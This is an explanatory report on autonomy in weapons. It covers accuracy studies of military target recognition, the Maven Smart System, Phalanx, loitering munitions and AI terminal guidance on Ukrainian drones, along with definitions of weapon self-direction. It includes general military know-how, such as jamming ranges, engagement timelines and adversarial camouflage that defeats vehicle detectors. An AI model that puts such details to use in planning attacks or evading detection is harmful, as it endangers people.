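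Shaya also measured the effect of the radar's downward angle while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 percent accurate at that angle. Across all combinations of training angles, average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Adding training angles helped only if one of them was closer to the test angle.

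Gaps in the collection hurt recognition of the affected vehicle types more when other types had no such gap. In one test, 30 types had training images at the test angle and 10 had images only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network recognised 9 percent of the images of those 10 types, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images at the test angle. It labelled nearly nine in ten of them as one of the other 30 types. Shaya calls these errors "confident", but the experiment recorded only the top-scoring label, not its score.

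Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. Because a radar operator knows the viewing angle, the system could compare it with the nearest angle in its collection and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The system would then be self-sufficient within a range of angles and rely on the analyst outside it. A similar rule for terrain or camouflage would be harder to write because neither has a ready numerical measure.

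Camouflage also greatly reduces detection accuracy in photographs. Stein and colleagues, mostly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones, covering seven types. They measured its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that depends on both labelling the vehicle correctly and placing a box accurately around it. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles of the same seven types and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the pictures were close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart.

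The researchers then used an image generator to add artificial foliage and netting to some of the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9. Even plain black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6, perhaps because they taught the network to recognize a vehicle from only part of it. The initial drop in the score is firmer evidence than the recovery, because the researchers highlighted the mixture of real and artificial pictures that worked best. Both results come from a single detector.

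An enemy can also design camouflage to defeat a detector. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that such patterns kept working when the researchers used Photoshop to place the vehicles in other scenes of the same kind, with different weather and seasons. It is not yet known how well the patterns would work on painted vehicles outdoors.

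The evidence on weather is weaker. Liu and colleagues flew without rain, mostly at night and in light winds. These limited conditions matter less for radar, which works through cloud, than they would for a camera. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested image recognition in simulated rain.

None of these researchers was trying to sell a weapon, and Liu and colleagues reported poor results for their own laboratory's programs. The researchers' figures are therefore more credible than a manufacturer's, although they come from tests of research software rather than deployed systems. Claims about deployed systems mostly come from people with a stake in them. For instance, the higher hit rates for last-stage drone guidance in Ukraine come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Those rates are also for an easier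 task, tracking an object that a pilot has already chosen.

### Maven and its analysts

The American military's Maven Smart System does much of the analysis for a whole theatre of war and leaves the strike to people. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 after drones in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes how the system works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, drawing on Palantir documents, public demonstrations and interviews from a recent book.

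The system combines many sources of data on one map. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition programs search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and follows the result on the same screen.

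Language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude had filled this role, but the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on how the model could be used, and CSIS couldn't establish which model would replace it.

Maven spread quickly in 2026. In March, a Pentagon memo made it a permanent budgeted programme, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was already using it. An official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon was also extending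 it to logistics and budgeting, so many of the new users may not be involved in targeting.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven gets satellite images to commanders in minutes instead of hours, with targets already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). He also credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as one with more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes.

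These figures measure speed, staffing and output, not how often the software identifies objects correctly. A count of strikes can't measure that either, because it includes both objects the software found and ones analysts had already listed. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but gives no accuracy figure. ARI, an American policy group that wants Congress to regulate autonomous weapons, calls Maven the clearest example of automated recognition that improves accuracy, but the nearest reference in its paper is to a report from 2016, the year before the project began.

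The same paper gives a more telling example, from a CSIS podcast. Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on images of Afghanistan. When American staff tried to use it to track refugees in Ukraine at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, they found it useless until new satellite images of Ukraine were added to its training data. The account is third-hand and gives no numbers, but it is consistent with the results on new terrain. In this account, people also had to notice the failure and supply the missing images.

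Maven is probably self-sufficient at some narrow analytical tasks, such as counting vehicles in a clear image of familiar ground. Testing whether it is self-sufficient at identifying targets would require removing the analysts' checks and seeing whether the labels still met the required standard. The share of labels that analysts reject would be a rough substitute for this test. Analysts who reject one label in a hundred are mostly confirming analysis that the machine has already done, while those who reject four in five, as in the invented drone survey, are doing an essential part of the analysis themselves.

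## Self-sufficiency in decision and action

Maven's software puts yellow boxes around vehicles, but its users pick the target and order the strike. For a machine to decide by itself, a program has to take the identified objects, each with a position and perhaps a confidence score, and choose a course of action, which may be to do nothing.

### The parts of a decision

The program has to check each object against engagement criteria, the conditions that an object must meet before the weapon may attack it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes weapons that compare what they sense with a library of approved targets and don't attack if nothing matches. Criteria can also cover place and time, so that the weapon doesn't attack a radar of the right type if it is a mile outside the search area.

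If several objects pass, the program has to rank them. Guns that defend ships generally engage the most imminent threat first, according to SIPRI, and a program can find it by dividing each missile's distance by its speed. A missile 9 kilometres away that flies at 600 metres a second will arrive in 15 seconds. One 6 kilometres away that flies at 300 metres a second will take 20 seconds, so the program ranks it second.

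Choosing a weapon mostly means matching range, flight time and warhead to the target, and Maven already ranks weapons for its users. But people sometimes find an option that isn't on the usual list. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula recalls commanding the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Iraqi troops had placed anti-aircraft weapons close to legally protected sites, so he ordered attacks with bombs that contained no explosive. A program could have made the same choice only if someone had thought to include inert bombs among its options.

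Timing also matters, because firing early leaves room for another attempt, while firing late usually improves the aim. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which must shoot down incoming missiles too quickly for a person to make any decisions. SIPRI cites a report that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of 0.5 milliseconds, 10 metres would be enough.

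A program also needs rules for when to hold fire. Israel's Iron Dome uses physics to estimate where an incoming rocket will land, then determines whether the rocket is worth intercepting. That second step depends on people having decided beforehand which places are worth defending.

Engineers can write rules about distance, speed, radar type and blast radius, but a rule for what a target is worth is harder to write. The software on the Swedish drone ranked the engineering vehicle above everything else it had found. In a real battle, that ranking would be right only if the commander cared more about, say, stopping the enemy from clearing mines than about destroying a gun. A ship's gun, by contrast, can rank missiles by arrival time because its crew want the same thing in every attack.

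### Weighing civilian harm

The rule of proportionality in the law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Applying the rule requires estimating the harm and the advantage, then judging whether the harm is excessive.

A program can help estimate harm. Suppose a missile aimed at a radar would also damage a house where ten people are asleep, and each of them has a 20 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.2 = 2. A program can do this calculation as well as a person can, and either would need to know how many people are in the house. But the calculation doesn't show whether destroying the radar would justify two deaths.

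Sceptics doubt that any program could judge whether the advantage of destroying a radar justifies the loss of life. Lives and radars can't be measured in a common unit. The advantage also depends on plans that a weapon's sensors can't detect, since a radar may matter a great deal on the night before an air raid and hardly at all if commanders have cancelled the raid. Engineers could try to train a network on past decisions, but they would need many cases with agreed answers, and officers and lawyers disagree about the hard ones. Some sceptics add that a human should make such a decision personally. This objection would apply even if the machine's answers were perfect, so it is a reason to limit the machine's freedom rather than to doubt its ability.

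Deptula, a retired American general, is more hopeful. He says it "seems possible" to write algorithms that deal with ethical issues at the speed of combat and within the law, and he points out that they would not be affected by stress, hunger or lack of sleep. He doesn't explain how an algorithm would compare lives with military advantage.

The destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 supports automating analysis much more than it supports automating proportionality. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot the airliner down and killed 290 people, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and using a civilian frequency. Work thinks better automation might have prevented this. But the crew believed they were shooting at an attacking warplane, and nobody on board was weighing passengers' lives against a military advantage.

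A more modest position is that a commander can make the judgement in advance and turn it into limits that a machine can check. For example, the commander might decide that a certain type of radar is worth attacking for the next twenty minutes, inside a marked area, if no building stands within 200 metres. The machine then has to recognise the radar and measure distances. Work writes that American forces have for decades trusted weapons to make the final choice of target, especially beyond the operator's line of sight.

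This can work, but it doesn't make the machine self-sufficient at judging proportionality. The commander has done that part of the decision stage for it, much as someone who supplies coordinates has already found the target. Sceptics and supporters could therefore agree about what the machine can do and disagree only about how long the commander's judgement stays valid after the weapon is launched.

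Two American weapons that Work describes suggest that how long a commander's judgement stays sound depends heavily on the surroundings. CAPTOR was a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. A judgement made when the navy laid the mine could still be sound much later, because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its target library. On land, a civilian vehicle such as a school bus can enter the search area after the commander has made the judgement. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially with a larger area or a longer search.

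The commander also has to know how the program will apply the limits. ARI contrasts the fixed if-then rules of systems such as Aegis, which engineers can trace from input to output, with rules that a network has learned from data. A commander can read a written rule before approving it, but may have only past test results to judge a learned rule by.

### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that shares a mount with two radars and protects a ship against missiles that get past its other defences. The table shows one engagement, using distances from NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. The times are for a missile flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second.

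| Distance from ship | Time to impact | What Phalanx does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles | 62 seconds | The search radar picks up the missile, and the software starts a track |
| 10 to 5 miles | 62 to 31 seconds | The software checks the track against its threat rules and gives it a priority |
| 5 miles | 31 seconds | The second radar locks on |
| About 2 miles | 12 seconds | The gun opens fire and keeps correcting its aim |
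| Nearer than 2 miles | Under 12 seconds | The software checks for a kill, then the gun keeps firing, turns to the next threat or stops |

To apply its threat rules, Phalanx checks whether an object is getting closer, whether it could hit the ship given its course and speed, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. Phalanx doesn't determine whose object it is and can't read the identification signals that friendly aircraft send out, so it may treat a friendly aircraft as a threat if the aircraft's flight path and speed fit the rules.

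While the gun fires, its radar tracks both the missile and the bullets. Navy Advancement, a training text, calls this closed-loop spotting. If the bullets pass to the left of the missile, the gun moves to the right. The gun doesn't need to predict the wind or the missile's movements perfectly, because it can measure and reduce its own error.

Phalanx counts a missile as killed if it vanishes from the radar, or if it abruptly changes speed and direction as its airframe breaks up. The gun then engages the next threat. The system can process up to six threats at a time, and the results of each burst determine what it does next, without human input. But sailors have to reload the gun after about 21 seconds of firing, because the current version fires 75 rounds a second from a drum of 1,550.

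The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) calls Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon that can do all this by itself, from search to kill assessment. This is the Navy's description of its own weapon, but there is also some evidence of performance. In 1977 trials, the gun picked out small missile-like targets close to islands and through heavy jamming. In the Red Sea, according to National Security Journal, it shot down a Houthi missile that had come within a mile of a destroyer.

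During the Gulf War in 1991, an Iraqi missile approached a group of ships, and the battleship Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate Jarrett fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds. Nobody was hurt. In 1987, Iraqi missiles hit the frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's Phalanx was on standby, so its ability to engage missiles by itself did not protect the ship.

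A third accident is less clear evidence about automation. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. The radar had locked onto the aircraft instead of the target behind it. But according to NavWeaps, investigators found that the gun was under manual control and that an officer had given the order to fire too early. National Security Journal cites an attack on a friendly American jet, apparently this one, as an example of the dangers of the gun's autonomy.

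Phalanx can do so much alone because it works in a very narrow setting. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. Radar measures distance and speed directly, so the software doesn't have to recognise a shape in a cluttered picture. A missile carries no passengers, and houses are seldom within range at sea. The designers could therefore make the value judgement once, in favour of protecting the ship.

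Using a weapon in a wider range of settings requires changes to its design. The US Army uses Phalanx on land to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, firing rounds that self-destruct in flight so that live ammunition doesn't fall on people below. The newer naval version can also attack boats and helicopters, which have people in them. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, this version has control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages it.

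### From release to impact

The action stage begins with release, when a gun fires or an aircraft drops a bomb. Guidance steers the weapon towards the target area. In terminal homing, the last part of the flight, the weapon steers by sensing the target itself. It may also have to abort by turning away, or by destroying or disarming itself. A strike isn't complete until its results have been assessed, although that assessment belongs to the next cycle.

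Fire-and-forget weapons have guided themselves to their targets for more than eighty years. A person selects the target, fires, and can then turn to something else. In May 1943, American forces first used a torpedo called Fido, which had underwater microphones around its middle and steered towards the noise of a German submarine. An anti-ship glide bomb with its own radar followed in 1945, and a heat-seeking air-to-air missile in 1958. In the current war, Ukrainian soldiers have used the Javelin, which homes in on a tank by its infrared image.

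These weapons contain a small loop of their own. Fido had to hear the submarine, work out its direction, turn and listen again. But the crew who dropped the torpedo made the larger decision to attack that submarine. The weapon was self-sufficient at action, with just enough sensing and analysis to carry it out.

Work's list of fire-and-forget weapons also includes laser-guided and GPS-guided bombs. Neither is self-sufficient by the definition used here, because a laser-guided bomb normally needs someone to keep a laser on the target until impact, and a GPS-guided bomb relies on satellites that other people run.

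Some munitions also carry out a small part of the decision. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles chosen by a person. Each warhead uses laser and infrared sensors to select an armoured vehicle within that group by itself.

Homing is fairly easy to automate because success is simple to measure. If the target drifts from the centre of the sensor's view, the weapon turns until the target is centred again. Aborting is harder to automate because it has no such measure, and a missile can track a lorry perfectly while children climb into the back. It will continue unless it can detect them and has a rule for stopping. A person with a data link could call it off, but a weapon that doesn't need a link may not have one. Designers can at least choose a safe default. Israel's Trophy active protection system, when mounted on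 an unmanned vehicle, reportedly shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator.

### Last-stage guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine's most common strike drones are small, cheap machines that a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* attributes their frequent failures in the last few hundred metres to blocked or delayed signals. Portable jammers can block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle. Hills and buildings can also block them. Even a working link may have a delay of two to three seconds, during which a lorry moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 to 42 metres.

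Last-stage guidance takes over after the pilot has flown the drone within sight of the target vehicle, confirmed it and marked it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then searches each new image for the same object and steers towards it. The camera, computer and motors are all on board, so this part of the flight needs no radio link. If the pilot marks the target from outside the jammer's range, the drone can keep tracking it while flying through the jamming. At 25 metres a second, it would cross 300 metres in 12 seconds. A longer-range jammer can still defeat the drone by cutting off the video before the pilot has marked a target.

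NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that reporters watched. A pilot from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law flew a drone towards a car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car, waited for the drone to lock on and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew to the car by itself. The company says that its guidance covers the last 500 metres. The reporters' account is direct evidence that a drone can follow a moving vehicle after a person has chosen it. However, the company ran the test, the drone carried no explosive, and NPR mentions no jamming, smoke or camouflage.

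The technology has spread quickly. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with some AI on board, about one in 200 of the nearly two million it acquired that year. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described such functions as limited steps toward drones that run fully on AI. Trench Art dates the first large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025, and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that people were still flying drones to the target area by hand in June 2026.

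How much the guidance helps is less certain. No independent test seems to have confirmed the rise in hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent that CSIS's interviewees reported. The hit rate without guidance is also in doubt. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. An unnamed official gave Reuters the same 30–50 percent for manually controlled drones in general, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Depending on the figures compared, guidance multiplies the hit rate by 1.4 to 8.

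CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This fits the hit rates, since a 12 percent chance of success means about eight drones per hit on average and a 75 percent chance means 1.3. Both claims come from the same study, so neither independently confirms the other. "Hit" is also a loose term here, since the drone is likely to strike the tank or trench somewhere, but not necessarily where it would do the most damage.

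Pilots disagree about how well AI targeting works. One told Reuters, as cited in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, that he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and would never have reached it without the guidance. Another, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles driving over rough ground. CSIS says the VGI-9 guidance system can strike targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. CSIS and the second pilot could both be right if that speed was on a smooth road or the pilot's unit had a different system.

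### Drones said to search for themselves

Some accounts describe drones that find their own targets. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert describes a drone that an operator guides to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target without contact with the operator. He thinks the operator will still be necessary for years. He warns that on a 200-kilometre flight, an error could make the drone a threat to civilians or its own side. ZIR, which makes guidance kits, told CSIS that it was working towards drones that search a set zone and attack what they find there.

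These statements describe what drones can do or will soon do, and no independently confirmed combat case seems to be public. Manufacturers' descriptions can be unclear. The head of The Fourth Law told NPR that software like his makes it possible to choose a target autonomously, but his staff said that people select the targets, and he himself described drones that decide on targets as a future development.

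In a simple case, a drone with last-stage guidance follows one particular object that a person chose. A searching drone starts with a description, such as "tank", and attacks something that fits it. The difference blurs if the first drone loses its lock. Suppose a tank drives behind a barn and two tanks of the same model come out on the other side. Software that can reacquire a target will pick one, perhaps the wrong one. For a second or two the drone has been searching by description, even though its pilot chose a target.

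### Checking the result

Most of these drones explode on impact, destroying their cameras, so the last image shows the target just before the explosion. Another drone or a person has to check whether the explosive went off and whether the tank can still move. Javelin missiles and torpedoes have the same limitation. Each weapon repeatedly corrects its course on the way to the target but cannot assess the result of its attack.

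Assessing damage would often be difficult even if the sensor survived. Smoke can hide a vehicle for minutes. A tank with a small hole in its side may have a dead crew, or its gun may still work, and a collapsed roof reveals little about the state of equipment in the basement. Stored pictures of intact vehicles can help with analysis before a strike, but they are less useful afterward because damage looks different each time.

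Reported hit rates depend on the same checks. If a unit hits its targets 60 percent of the time but records 30 percent of its misses as hits, its reported rate will be 72 percent (60 + 0.3 × 40). The pilot who reached a target 20 kilometres away could say only that it appeared to be a tank.

Poor assessment also removes much of the benefit of a second attempt. Two independent attempts, each with a 0.80 chance of success, reach a 96 percent success rate only if the machine always detects that the first has failed. If it detects half of its failures, it makes a second attempt in 10 cases out of 100 instead of 20, and the success rate drops to 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.88. A machine that mistakes a miss for a hit also moves on and leaves the enemy target functioning.

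Phalanx avoids most of this trouble because its radar survives the engagement, a broken missile behaves very differently from an intact one, and the result is clear within seconds. But it checks only whether the object is still a threat. The A-6 it shot down in 1996 would have counted as a kill by the same criteria, since the aircraft broke off its course and fell into the sea, and the system had no way to detect that it had hit the wrong target.

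A targeting loop can be closed for one purpose and open for another. Phalanx uses feedback to determine whether to keep firing, but not whether it should have fired in the first place. A one-way drone uses feedback only to steer. Anyone who calls a system's loop closed should be able to say which result the machine checks and what it does differently when the check fails.

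## What self-direction means in the use of force

The Phalanx guns on the frigates Stark and Jarrett could do much the same things, but their crews allowed them different degrees of self-direction. The Stark's gun was on standby and was not authorized to fire, while the Jarrett's was in automatic mode and could fire without a sailor's approval.

Self-direction is how free a system is from outside control in choosing the target, place and time for using force. Bradshaw and colleagues, who call it self-directedness, compare it to the political freedom of an "autonomous region". Such a region can govern itself even if it buys all its food and electricity from elsewhere.

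A machine settles a question if people have left it open and the answer depends on how the machine processes what it senses. Someone who launches a weapon at "any tank in this valley" hasn't said which tank. If the weapon's sensors and software then determine which one it hits, the weapon has settled that question, although it has no will and hasn't deliberated. An unguided shell blown off course by the wind may also hit something its crew didn't choose, but the shell hasn't settled anything because it processes no information.

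### Ability is built and freedom is granted

Commanders grant a machine self-direction with an order, a switch or a rule of engagement, and they can often withdraw it in seconds. Self-sufficiency comes from better sensors, software and motors, which can take engineers years to build. Bradshaw and colleagues stress that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines, and that a machine's capabilities don't guarantee that anyone will let it use them.

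Inspecting a weapon therefore cannot show how much it is allowed to do on its own, because that depends on the orders its users are given. A manufacturer's brochure may show what a munition can do, but not what it is permitted to do. Watts and Bode, in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, collected public information on 24 loitering munitions. They warn that these systems may have autonomous features that armed forces have never used in the field, and that the rules of engagement are uncertain.

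Tactics can also limit a weapon's freedom. Scharre and Horowitz describe air-to-air missiles that lock on only after launch. The missile carries no data about any particular aircraft. It flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and homes in on an aircraft that fits its parameters. The pilot therefore has to launch it so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view. If the pilot launched it towards a mixed group of aircraft, the same software would select which one to hit.

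Building and granting partly overlap. If engineers leave out a data link, nobody can call the weapon off after launch, even if a commander wants to. But the commander still chooses whether to launch such a weapon, and at what target.

Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, distinguishes three ways for people to govern a weapon. Direction means specifying in advance what it will do, from its original program to the orders for a particular attack. Monitoring means observing it, and control means being able to intervene while it operates. Direction and control both reduce self-direction, but monitoring alone doesn't, since a person who can only watch a video feed has no influence on what the weapon hits. A supervisor with a stop button has some control if there is time to use it.

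### Four things to fix or leave open

People can fix or leave open four things about an attack: the goal, the target description, the particular target, and the time and place. For example, a commander's goal might be to protect aircraft from enemy air defences. The target description is the class of objects that the weapon may attack, such as radars of a certain type. The particular target might be the radar on a certain hilltop, and the time and place might be 3:10 a.m. at that hilltop.

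| Case | Goal | Target description | Particular target | Time and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile sent to coordinates | People | People | People | People |
| Homing missile fired at one tank | People | People | People | People choose when to fire, and the tank's movements determine where it is hit |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | People | People | Gun | People choose when to switch it on, and the gun settles when to fire |
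| Imaginary machine told only to protect a bridge | People | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Usually, leaving one of these open also leaves open everything to its right. But people can also choose a particular target and leave the timing to the weapon, as when they order a drone to destroy one lorry as soon as it leaves town. Scherer notes that a weapon can be self-directed in timing and means even if a person has selected its target. This freedom can matter a great deal, because the lorry may be carrying a family by the time it leaves town.

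When the facts change after an order is given, it matters whether the order picked out a particular target or gave a description. If a commander picks out one tank and friendly troops capture it overnight, the order still applies to that tank. If the order is "any tank north of the river", a tank that arrives at dawn becomes a target, because a description also covers objects that nobody on the attacking side has seen or thought about.

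Some target descriptions are so narrow that only one object fits, like the photograph of one particular lorry, and others are so loose that the software has to work out much of what they mean. "Threat" leaves far more room for interpretation than "T-90 tank" does, unless someone has defined "threat" as precisely as the Phalanx's designers did.

A mistake doesn't count as extra freedom. If a drone permitted to attack tanks hits a combine harvester, it was still only free to choose among tanks. Its analysis wasn't good enough to keep it within that limit.

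### The Harpy

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that destroys radars. Its crew launches it towards a wide area, where it flies a search pattern. If it detects a radar that meets its criteria, it dives into the radar. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the crew knows what class of target the Harpy will attack but not which radar it will hit.

People set the goal, the class of radar and the search area in advance, and the Harpy selects which radar to attack and when. The enemy also has some influence, because the Harpy can't detect a radar that the enemy has switched off.

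The American HARM missile also homes in on radars, but a pilot has to fire it at a specific one. Scharre and Horowitz give the HARM a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, which takes at least 2.7 hours. If no radar is in front of the HARM when it starts searching, it will probably run out of fuel, whereas a Harpy can go on searching.

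Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than those of a homing missile. The two weapons may recognise a radar equally well, but only the homing missile leaves the choice of radar to the pilot. The loitering munition's endurance makes greater self-direction possible by giving it time to find targets that nobody has located, though endurance isn't itself a sign of self-sufficiency. But if a crew sent a Harpy to an area where they knew there was only one radar, the weapon would have no choice of target.

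Weapons are usually given this freedom because their operators don't know where the target is. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* explains that the longer flight time lets a munition look for unknown missile sites as well as known ones. Palladyne AI's product page *HARPY* likewise advertises that crews can launch the weapon without knowing the target's location. It also calls the Harpy "fully autonomous", a looser claim that is useful for marketing.

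Target descriptions have since become more varied. A 2023 article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports that later loitering munitions attack people and many kinds of object, including in populated areas. In many of these weapons a person still releases the force, so a wider range of targets hasn't always brought more self-direction. But the technique of matching a target description is easy to apply to new kinds of target. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a munition that flies to an area and runs an image classifier on successive pictures until it finds a Russian tank, then destroys it. The munition attacks the first match without ranking the tanks.

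### Counting what people leave open

Suppose that 40 radars in a Harpy's search area fit its target description, and that the launch crew has no reason to expect it to hit one rather than another. The launch is the last human decision, and it leaves 40 possible targets. Information theory measures this kind of gap in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that divides the possibilities in half. Five such questions can single out one object from 32, and six can single out one from 64, so 40 objects need something in between:

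log₂(40) ≈ 5.3 bits.

The Harpy settles those 5.3 bits when it chooses a radar. If a person had designated one radar, leaving only one possibility, the weapon would settle log₂(1) = 0 bits. Halving the number of radars in the search area to 20 would leave it 4.3 bits to settle, one fewer.

The CBU-105, which carries many small warheads, falls between these cases. If a person has chosen a group of eight vehicles, a warhead that selects one of them settles log₂(8) = 3 bits. Scharre and Horowitz still class such a bomb with weapons whose targets people choose, because a person has decided to attack that specific group.

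This calculation illustrates self-direction, but it is not an accepted measure of it. For one thing, the result depends on what the crew knows. If they are 90 percent sure that the Harpy will hit the radar nearest its entry point, and the remaining 10 percent is split evenly among the other 39, the uncertainty drops to about 1 bit, although the weapon and the area are the same.

The number of bits also doesn't measure what is at stake. A choice between two lorries counts as one bit whether both carry ammunition or one carries refugees. The calculation leaves out whatever a machine does before the last human decision. If software reduces 40 candidates to a shortlist of four and an officer picks one, the weapon itself chooses nothing, but the software has contributed 3.3 of the 5.3 bits. The officer may never learn what the other 36 objects were.

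### Understanding intent and setting goals

A Harpy has some self-direction by this account, even if it only compares signals with a list. Many people would find that standard far too low. On what Lundgren and Wood call the "demanding" view, a machine is autonomous only if it can do more, such as understand a commander's intent, set its own goals or change its own rules.

British military doctrine used to call a system autonomous only if it could understand intent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) defined an automated system as one that follows predefined rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It could choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight, and its individual actions might be unpredictable.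 The document also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that such systems did not yet exist.

The UK government's web page for the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* now lists the doctrine as withdrawn and superseded by *UK Air Power*. According to Lundgren and Wood, the 2022 version of *UK Air Power* has a softer definition, but one that is still narrower than most others in use.

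The old doctrine identified a real difference between a machine that must work out what to attack from the order "protect the bridge" and a Harpy, which is given a list of what to attack. But if autonomy starts only with the first kind of order, the Harpy falls into the same category as a bomb that flies to fixed coordinates. Understanding an order is also an ability, so it belongs with self-sufficiency. A machine could understand its commander perfectly and still need approval before every shot.

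Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, object that the doctrine defined autonomous weapons by cognitive abilities that AI systems lacked and were very unlikely to gain. A promise not to build such weapons would therefore leave Britain free to build almost anything else. The objection holds even if their forecast is wrong, and the forecast looks less certain now than it did in 2022. Language models can already suggest courses of action to military staff, and people disagree about whether they understand anything. A government that used the old definition would have to settle that dispute before it could say whether it owned an autonomous weapon.

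Requiring a machine to set its own goals causes a similar problem. Bradshaw and colleagues cite Michael Luck and his co-authors, who wanted to define autonomy by whether a system generates its own goals. But "goal" can mean almost anything from winning a war to reaching the next hilltop. A drone that plans its own route sets itself small goals all the time. If only the largest goals count, probably no existing weapon qualifies, and we can't use the definition to distinguish a Harpy from a HARM.

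### Changing its own rules

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions of autonomous weapons and proposed their own, which they meant to be neutral. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. It "may also" have some ability to change its transition rules, the rules for moving from one state to another. People deploy it to exert kinetic force (physical force, such as a blast) against a person or an object. It can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention, and it may or may not operate under human control.

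A thermostat shows the difference between changing state and changing a rule. It changes state when it switches from "off" to "heating". It does so by following a rule, such as to start heating below 19 degrees, and a learning thermostat changes that rule when it lowers the threshold to 17 at night. A Harpy changes state when it stops searching and starts to dive, but it can do this without changing any rule.

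Taddeo and Blanchard take the idea of internal states from computer science and use it to exclude landmines, which only react to a trigger. They mention rule changes because weapons increasingly contain software that can learn. Learning may help a weapon cope with fast-changing situations, but it also makes the weapon harder to predict. They treat human control separately, since a machine that needs no intervention can still be under human control. This lets them ask how much control people should keep, however capable the machines become.

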